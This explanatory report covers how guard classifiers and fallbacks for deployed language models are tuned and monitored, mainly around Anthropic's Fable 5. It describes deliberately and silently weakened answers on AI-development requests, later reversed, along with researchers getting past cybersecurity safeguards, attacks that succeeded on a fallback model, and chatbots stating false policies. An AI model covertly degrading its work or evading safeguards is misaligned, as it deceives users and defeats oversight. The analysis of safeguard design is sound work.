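The system stops everything that a guard classifier scores above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Neither rate gives the share of flagged requests that are harmful, because that also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a guard flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, about 10,100 in all, so only about one stop in 100 prevents any harm. The table compares this threshold with two higher ones for the same invented guard:

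| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful share of stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

Moving from the low threshold to the middle one lets through four more harmful requests and avoids stopping about 9,000 harmless ones. The change is worthwhile unless missing a harmful request is more than about 2,250 times as bad as stopping a harmless one.

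For a single request, the comparison works like Chow's rule. If $p$ is the probability that the request is harmful, $C_s$ the cost of stopping a harmless request and $C_m$ the cost of missing a harmful one, the system should stop the request when

$$p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_m}$$

If a wrong stop costs €1 and a miss costs €10,000, the threshold for stopping a request is about a 0.01% probability of harm, so the guard should stop even a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless. If the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, a wrong stop might cost only 10 cents, and the threshold falls to 0.001%. A good fallback therefore justifies stopping more requests, but each stop prevents less harm if the weaker model can give some of the same harmful help.

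### Calibration and running costs

The formula requires the true probability, and a guard's score is a poor estimate of it. In 2024, Hongfu Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found them overconfident, with much worse calibration on requests written to get past them. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the answer being checked. Temperature scaling improved calibration. Those guards are old, but a better model can still overestimate the probability of harm if harmful requests are much rarer in service than in the test set. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one. In traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means a probability of only about 0.09%.

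As with confidence signals, an operator can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold from measured error rates, but that takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, an operator needs about 30,000 harmless requests with none wrongly flagged. The true positive rate is even harder to measure, because someone would have to check a million real requests to find 100 harmful ones.

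One way around this is to compare the guard with a stronger one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has run since June. After each answer, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused it, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. This takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

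On Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they exclude harm that both missed. The monitor also detected large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. A false positive rate of 1% would be a problem for a guard that blocks conversations, but this monitor only sends them for review, and reviewers can use the priority score to decide where to start.

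Anthropic has published figures on refusals and computation for guards that do block. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), trained from written rules about what to block, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. A successor from January 2026 refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier single-classifier design. Per million ordinary requests, the 2025 system added roughly 3,800 refusals, while the successor refused roughly 500 in total. Both systems covered a narrow range of weapons topics, where a low refusal rate is easier to achieve than across all of cybersecurity.

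Most of the saving comes from working in two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes a two-stage design for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines only the flagged traffic, and the system combines both results. If the second model adds 20% to the cost of each request it examines and examines 5% of requests, the average cost rises by only 1%. The probe can raise many false alarms, but it must miss very little, because the second model never checks unflagged traffic.

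### A threshold that moves with the context

A fixed threshold treats a novelist's murder scene like a threat. Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, published in February, propose adjusting it to the subject and the user:

$$\tau = \tau_{\text{base}} + \alpha \cdot \text{sensitivity} - \beta \cdot \text{trust}$$

The sensitivity term makes the system stricter in areas such as medicine, and the trust term makes it more lenient with users who have a good record. The base threshold for the harmful language detector is 0.8, which rises to 0.95 for medical prompts and falls to 0.70 for creative writing. Four more detectors check for low confidence, questions beyond the model's knowledge, an unsuitable tone and repetition. The system first runs keyword checks, which take little compute, and runs the full set of detectors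 only on prompts that remain unclear.

On a set of prompts from several subjects, the adaptive version reduced false positives from 15 to 3. Precision (the share of stops that were right) rose from 0.75 to 0.95, and recall (the true positive rate) rose from 0.80 to 0.98. In creative writing, the false positive rate fell from 25% to 3%.

The idea is sensible and resembles fitting a separate threshold for each group of inputs, but the evidence for this system is weak. Sharma and colleagues don't give the size of the test set, but the reported rates suggest it had only about 55 harmful prompts. The false positive rate on medical prompts fell from 15% to 2%, which is hard to explain from the published rule. The fixed-threshold version used 0.6 for every detector, and a prompt passes the harmful-language detector only if it scores at least the threshold. Raising that threshold to 0.95 should have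 stopped more medical prompts. The formula for the confidence score is also a problem, because the score rises with the model's uncertainty but the rule stops prompts with low scores. Followed literally, the formula and rule would make the system abstain when the model's uncertainty is low.

In a strict mode, tested on 600 prompts, the system had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. A filter that blocked everything would get the same scores if half the prompts were harmful. The system took 43 milliseconds on average, compared with 450 for the commercial product Guardrails AI. This comparison is also doubtful, because the researchers only simulated Guardrails AI and their own formula predicts 4.3 milliseconds for the adaptive system, a tenth of what they measured.

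Even if every figure is right, the precision of 0.95 would not carry over to ordinary traffic. If 100 of a million requests were harmful, a system with a false positive rate of 2 to 3% would catch 98 of them and stop 20,000 to 30,000 harmless requests. Operators who like the idea should test it on their own traffic and compare it with a fixed threshold tuned just as carefully.

### Fable 5 at launch

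Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved partners who defend important software. Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Programs that called the model directly got a refusal instead, unless the developer had set up a fallback.

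Anthropic considered Fable 5 capable enough in these areas to give attackers serious help, so it tuned the classifiers conservatively and told users to expect some harmless requests to trigger them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this caution a "safety margin". The classifiers deliberately cover requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. The margin also protects against mistakes, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and in biology and chemistry it covered most requests.

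Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says that the company put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The company expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request must have been lower. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, a session of 50 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one fallback, and a session of 500 would have a 39% chance. In practice triggers cluster by subject, but long tasks still give the classifiers more chances to trigger. The average is also a poor guide to any particular user's experience, since a virologist would get a fallback on almost every request while a novelist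 might never get one.

Users soon reported false positives. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, agreed that they were overeager but defended the decision to launch, arguing that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without them and that users would then have got Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time.

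That argument works for someone whose requests rarely trigger a classifier. It is much weaker for a biologist, who would get Opus for most questions and had to accept that Anthropic would keep every conversation for 30 days. It also depends on users knowing which model answered.

### How fallbacks changed the benchmark scores

Independent testers had to decide what a fallback counts as. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares their choices. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone:

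| Test | With fallback answers | Refusals as failures | Fable 5's own answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, overall | 75.1% | 74.9% | Not given |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions (Vals AI) | 93.2% | 55.6% | Not given |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | Not given | 22.8% |

The overall Vals score barely changed because few of its questions involved the restricted subjects. On GPQA Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The gap between the two scores means that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions in Fable 5's place.

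On Agents' Last Exam, tasks that involved a switch to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%. The testers reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, but if the combined score of 22.0% is a plain average over tasks, only about 15% involved a switch, so the two figures probably measure different things. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on both the full set (24.0%) and the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone (23.8%).

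Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers, which occurred in about 8% of tasks, in its overall index, and Fable 5 ranked first. ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests because of the 30-day retention rule.

The right way to count depends on the reader. An insurer that has switched on automatic fallback should use the combined score, and one that has not should count refusals as failures. A researcher studying the model's own capability needs to compare the answers it produced itself with other models' answers to the same questions. All of these scores can change, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers without changing the model. Evaluators could find the fallbacks, although Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

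### The hidden intervention

For a fourth subject, the development of advanced language models, Anthropic originally chose a safeguard that left no such trace. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the description from the first version of the system card. When someone asked for help with work such as training pipelines for large models or AI chip design, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without telling the user. The possible methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote (as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma) and making small changes to its trained parameters.

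Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened roughly 30% of their answers. The share would be smaller if they used the model more than average, as AI developers probably do.

Anthropic's main reason was that recent models can speed up the development of their successors. It feared that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but an automatic safeguard would also restrict developers willing to break those terms.

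The passage drew protests within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, described losing access to leading models for research in an "under the table fashion" and called Anthropic anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would widen the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, pointed out that people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's could get worse help with the AI part of their work. Willison thought the fears behind the policy were close to science fiction and disliked a model that silently corrupts its replies.

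A hidden change is worse for evaluators than a fallback, because they can find fallbacks in a log and count them separately, but they can't identify weakened answers that carry no label. If Fable 5 did badly on a test of AI engineering, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the model lacked the skill or a safeguard had weakened its answers.

On 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The revised system card of 11 June describes a classifier that triggers a fallback to an Opus model, as in the other restricted subjects.

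The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the complaints about the restriction itself. Howard's objection applies equally to a visible block. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### Narrow and hidden, or broad and visible

The same post by Willison reproduces Anthropic's argument for the original, invisible safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until it gets through, so it has to withstand repeated attempts and takes time to build. An invisible safeguard gives them no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, launch sooner and stop very few legitimate requests. When it switched to visible safeguards, the company warned that false positives might increase for a while.

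Narrower targeting is a benefit, but each hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the request or go to another model, while one who receives a weakened answer without notice may spend a day looking for a fault in their own code. If a visible false positive wastes ten minutes and a hidden one wastes eight hours, the hidden safeguard does less harm overall only if it produces fewer than one forty-eighth as many false positives.

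Secrecy also prevents users from reporting false positives, because they don't know about them, so Anthropic would have lost its best source of corrections. Even users whose answers weren't weakened have reason to doubt them, since any poor answer about AI engineering could be deliberate. In fail-fast terms, the intervention was a silent failure that Anthropic introduced on purpose, and operators had no event that could trigger a fallback.

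It is uncertain how much the secrecy would have protected against determined developers. A well-equipped laboratory, the more important target, measures the results of its training runs and might notice that the advice was poor, while a student would be less likely to notice. Anthropic had also announced the policy in a public document, so any developer could have been on guard.

Later evidence suggests that a visible safeguard on this subject can also be fairly precise. By September, the subject was among the categories with Anthropic's lowest false positive rates. Anthropic has not published the rates, so outsiders cannot compare them with those of the hidden version. The ranking is consistent with Anthropic's claim that a visible safeguard takes time to get right, but it took at most about three months. A company can keep the details of its classifier private and still tell each user when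 it has fired.

### From the July classifier to Fable 5.2

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its tests showed that weaker models could already do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so the incident was one of the borderline cases that the safeguards block as a precaution. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

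Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some users concluded that the company had made the model worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside testing firm reran its benchmark and found within a day that the model was unchanged, but a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Fallback notices had evidently not made this clear to people who judged the model by its overall results. An operator who sees quality drop should check which model answered before blaming the main one.

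In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards. Making the classifier more lenient on every biology request would have let more dangerous ones through, so the company rewrote its rules with advice from experts and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

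The 85% reduction applies only to biology-related fallbacks, so the effect on total fallbacks differed between products. If 60% of a product's fallbacks concerned biology, the total would fall by 51%. If only 10% did, it would fall by 8.5%, and a programmer might not notice any change. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer for the new classifier.

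Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that it came with adjusted safety interventions and new privacy protections for business users. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers flagged every harmful example and blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5's. They were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, the more capable model.

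Part of the improvement came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are more often what attackers have. Such a change reduces fallbacks even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. For its test of defensive programming, Anthropic used another language model to decide which sessions were purely defensive, so that model's mistakes also affect the result.

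The release also allowed a direct estimate of how much the safeguards lower performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, so any gap between their scores comes from the safeguards or from chance. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards. But paddo says the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. If so, false positives caused the gap, and it would not appear in a test that used only security questions.

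paddo adds that in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack occurred while the fallback model was answering. A fallback that is safer because it knows less can be easier to manipulate. The insurer should therefore test its fallback with hostile emails as well as ordinary ones.

Anthropic has since extended the design to its Opus models. Some biology and AI-development requests to Opus 5.5 are rerouted to Opus 5, and risky cybersecurity requests to either model can be rerouted to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is also taking "a range of account trust signals" into account to reduce false positives. These signals resemble the trust term that Sharma and colleagues proposed, but Anthropic has not said how much difference they make.

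Fable 5.2, the November release, keeps the same categories of restriction, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, and those about dual-use biology or a narrow set of AI-development tasks go to Opus 5. Anthropic still warns users to expect high fallback rates on routine cybersecurity work.

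The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. In the Claude apps, a conversation stays on the Opus model after a fallback, and a user who switches back may trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. For the insurer, an attached toxicology report could trigger a classifier even if the email itself is harmless. The insurer's log should record which documents went into each call so that a developer can find the cause.

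## Records and incident reports from deployed systems

Companies rarely publish how well their stopping rules work in deployed systems. The best public record comes from a hospital, where a score predicted user dissatisfaction. Depending on the threshold, the score could accurately flag a few bad answers, or flag nearly all of them along with most of the good ones. Anthropic's incident reports describe users noticing a loss of quality before the company's own tests detected it.

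### Predicting rejected answers in a hospital

*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that staff at an academic medical center use to ask questions about patient records. Staff can rate each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between September 2025 and April 2026, they rated 1,196 of the 74,729 logged interactions (1.6%). The researchers kept only the first question of each conversation and dropped incomplete records and security tests, which left 878 ratings. A third were thumbs-down, which the researchers count as rejections.

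The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its inputs were the text of the question, the user's job, the department and which of two OpenAI models would answer. The system has all of this before it generates an answer, so it could abstain without generating one. The researchers chose the inputs and settings using the first 12 weeks of ratings. They then predicted the ratings of the next 19 weeks, retraining the regression every week.

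On the 427 ratings from those 19 weeks, the score had an AUROC of 0.72. The AUROC was 0.62 with only the question's text and 0.715 with everything except the text, so the text added almost nothing to information such as who was asking and which model would answer. GPT-4.1 did little better than chance when the researchers asked it to predict acceptance.

### One score, two thresholds

The researchers wanted to use the same score for withholding answers and for showing warnings. They chose the thresholds with the F-beta measure, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged questions whose answers users rejected) with recall $R$ (the share of rejected answers that the system flagged):

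$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. A smaller β gives more weight to precision and a larger one gives more weight to recall. For each β, the researchers took the threshold with the highest F-beta on four weeks of earlier ratings, then applied it to the 427 later ones:

| β | Threshold | Questions flagged | Rejections caught, of 168 | Precision |
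|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.833 | 25 | 22 (13%) | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.565 | 135 | 80 (48%) | 59% |
| 1 | 0.365 | 263 | 138 (82%) | 52% |
| 2 | 0.206 | 346 | 158 (94%) | 46% |
| 4 | 0.102 | 415 | 167 (99%) | 40% |

The strictest threshold suits withholding, because it would have stopped only three answers that users liked. But it would hardly have improved the system, since coverage would fall to 94% and the share of remaining answers that users rejected would fall only from 39% to 36%. The 88% precision is also uncertain because it is based on 25 questions. The Clopper–Pearson bound supports 95% confidence only that precision is above about 72%.

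The researchers propose using the two loosest thresholds for warnings and extra checks, where a false alarm does less harm. These thresholds catch 94% and 99% of rejections but flag 81% and 97% of all questions. Users would probably learn to ignore a warning that appears on almost every answer. The F-beta score doesn't reveal this problem. At β = 4, the system scores 0.915, while flagging every question would score 0.917.

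An operator who can judge how bad a missed rejection is relative to a needless warning can choose a threshold without β. Moving from the strictest threshold to the one for β = 2 catches 136 more rejections but flags 185 more good answers, which is worthwhile if a missed rejection is at least 1.4 times as bad as a needless warning. Moving on to the loosest threshold catches only 9 more rejections and adds 60 needless warnings, so a missed rejection would have to be at least 6.7 times as bad.

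A thumbs-down shows that a user was dissatisfied, but the answer may still have been correct. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of 10 rated answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Physicians who gave reasons complained of false information and missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker. The nurse practitioners may have needed less detail, or they may have overlooked similar errors. If they overlooked errors, the ratings record silent failures as successes, and a system trained on those ratings will let more such failures through.

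Registered nurses gave feedback unusually often and residents unusually rarely, so the rejection rate could be quite different for the 98% of interactions that received no feedback.

Sending every question to GPT-4.1 mini may be a simpler remedy than a threshold. Users rejected 47% of the rated answers from GPT-4o mini and 26% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. If the models caused that difference, rather than the mix of people using them, the switch would help more than the strictest threshold, without withholding any answers.

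### What practitioners say they do

Teams often limit agents by capping the number of steps, which requires no confidence signal. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that every step succeeds is 77% over five steps and 60% over ten.

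Only 31 respondents answered the question about checking output. Of these, 74% use human review, 52% use a model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules, often in combination. Even if the sample were random, the true share using human review could be from about 57% to 86%.

The interviewed teams that used a judge always combined it with human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample can reveal errors in responses the judge scored highly. An insurer could copy this design.

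Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues recruited mainly through their professional networks and events connected with Berkeley. They also looked for successful deployments, so teams that gave up are largely missing. They advise against treating their percentages as estimates for the whole industry.

A later and larger survey suggests that many teams record what their agents do without measuring how well they do it. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* collected 1,340 responses in November and December 2025. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had some way to observe the agents' behaviour, but only 45% evaluated quality on live traffic, and 23% did no evaluation. LangChain sells tools for both observation and evaluation. Because 63% of the respondents work in technology, companies in other industries may well do less of both.

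Better measurement doesn't automatically improve systems. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 practitioners, recommends changing how teams organise evaluation instead of inventing new metrics. Meanwhile, the risks are growing. Some of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed kept their agents read-only, but *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports that teams are now letting agents change data.

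### Three server faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. They were accidents, unlike the hidden intervention in Fable 5. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains each in unusual detail.

The longest-lasting fault sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

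On 25 August, a configuration error began to corrupt the model's output. The affected servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, producing, for example, Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic has not published the share of requests affected.

Another fault was in the top-k step, which picks out the most likely tokens. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so candidates have to be compared across several chips. In December 2024, engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. In August 2025, the engineers fixed this rounding problem and removed the workaround, which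 had also been masking a second bug. That bug was in the approximate version of top-k that the servers used to save time. It sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but gave no percentages. It has since switched to an exact top-k operation.

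The top-k fault shows why a confidence signal should refer to the answer the component gave. Suppose the insurer's component gives "home" a probability of 99% and "motor" 1%. If the top-k step wrongly drops "home", the component returns "motor" in the correct format. A threshold on the highest raw probability (99%) would pass this answer, while a threshold on the raw probability of the chosen token (1%) would stop it.

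### Why the tests missed the faults

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month. Its evaluations had missed the decline in output quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

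A fault that affects few requests barely changes average accuracy. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of test questions right but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.24 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would need about 250,000 questions before the drop and as many after it. With 16% misrouted, accuracy falls by 4.8 points, and about 740 questions each time would be enough. Even a large test misses the fault if it runs on a separate server that the fault doesn't affect. Anthropic plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

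### Three product changes in 2026

Claude Code users complained again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to changes in the product around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and the Cowork app, but not developers who called the models directly through the API.

One of the changes was to the default reasoning effort, which Anthropic lowered from high to medium on 4 March because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic announced the change within the product and let users switch back, but most kept the new default. After complaints, the company restored the high default on 7 April and called the change the wrong trade-off.

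On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a feature that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test did not catch the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

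On 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

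### Checks that could have found the problems sooner

The two reports contain enough detail to suggest an earlier check for each problem, though hindsight makes this easier:

| Problem | Days until fixed | Earlier check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 30 | Count short requests that reach long-input servers | Almost none |
| Corrupted text | 8 | Scan English answers for unexpected scripts | Almost none, with some false alarms on translations |
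| Lost likeliest token | 17 | Recompute the top token exactly for a small share of live requests | A little computation |
| Lower default effort | 34 | Try it on some users first and compare results | A slower release |
| Deleted reasoning | 15 | Raise an alarm if a session loses its reasoning twice | Almost none |
| Shorter answers | 4 | Run the broader tests before release | Thousands of test tasks |

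Half of these checks are ordinary code that tests whether the system did what its designers intended. They don't measure answer quality, so noise in quality scores doesn't affect them. Deleting the reasoning also raised running costs, because each deletion made the servers reprocess text that they would otherwise have kept in a cache. An alarm on that cache might have gone off before anyone worked out why Claude had become forgetful.

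The top-k check would have had to run on live traffic, because the bug came and went depending on the batch size, which operations ran before and after it, and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The scan for unexpected scripts, which Anthropic has since added to its release process, would not catch syntax errors in code, though a parser could.

Only the case of the shorter answers needed a large quality test. If the drop was from 70% of tasks solved to 67%, detecting it would take about 3,800 tasks for each version, which would cost about $7,600 in total at an assumed $1 per task. Fewer tasks would be needed if both versions attempted the same ones. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

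Anthropic had already measured the loss from changing the default reasoning effort but misjudged how much users would mind it, so a better test would not have settled the question. Operators can protect themselves against this kind of change by setting the effort level explicitly.

### Monitoring a model from outside

An operator can test cheaply whether a model has changed without access to the provider's servers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token and recorded the log-probabilities. These fluctuate slightly, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. At GPT-4.1 prices, this costs 14 cents a year. Two other methods, which compare longer answers or benchmark scores, cost $146 and $332 and were worse at detecting small changes that the researchers had introduced into test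 models.

Researchers monitored 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that providers had not announced. No provider confirmed any of them. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they couldn't share details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its text output alone. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. The method looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so that repeated requests at temperature zero return sometimes one and sometimes the other. After even a slight change to the model, the requests usually return the same token every time. Hourly checks with five such prompts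 cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, the researchers found eight lasting changes. The provider's public log records the cause of one: the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Both methods can miss faults like those of 2025. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, an hourly check will be misrouted only about once every five days. The method based on ties also needs a temperature near zero and a visible first token, which rules out many of the newest commercial models. An alarm shows only that something changed, and the change could be an improvement. The insurer would still have to rerun its labelled emails to find out whether its threshold still works.

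The more direct check is to have clerks review a random sample of the emails the component answered. Suppose the component handles 1,000 emails each working day and answers 850 of them with a 4% error rate. Reviewing 50 of those answers a day costs €1,000 a week and should find about 10 errors, or about 20 if the error rate doubles. An alarm set at 17 errors would go off by chance about one week in 40, and would catch the doubling in its first week about 80% of the time. The extra errors would cost €8,500 a week, so the review pays for itself if, once every two months, it ends such an episode a week sooner.

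Monitoring the handover rate takes no extra work, and on 1,000 emails a rise from 15 to 20% would be noticeable within a day. But the rate reveals only changes that make the component less confident. The top-k fault, for example, could turn "home" into "motor" without changing the number of handovers.

### Wrong answers in court

A confident wrong answer can also create a legal obligation, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which excluded applications after travel.

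Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The airline did not explain how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Either way, comparing the reply with the linked page before sending it could have caught the error.

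In a German case from 2026, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a cosmetic clinic whose AI chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as medical specialists. Neither had a specialist qualification, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. The clinic said that the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from the clinic's own website, which never made these claims.

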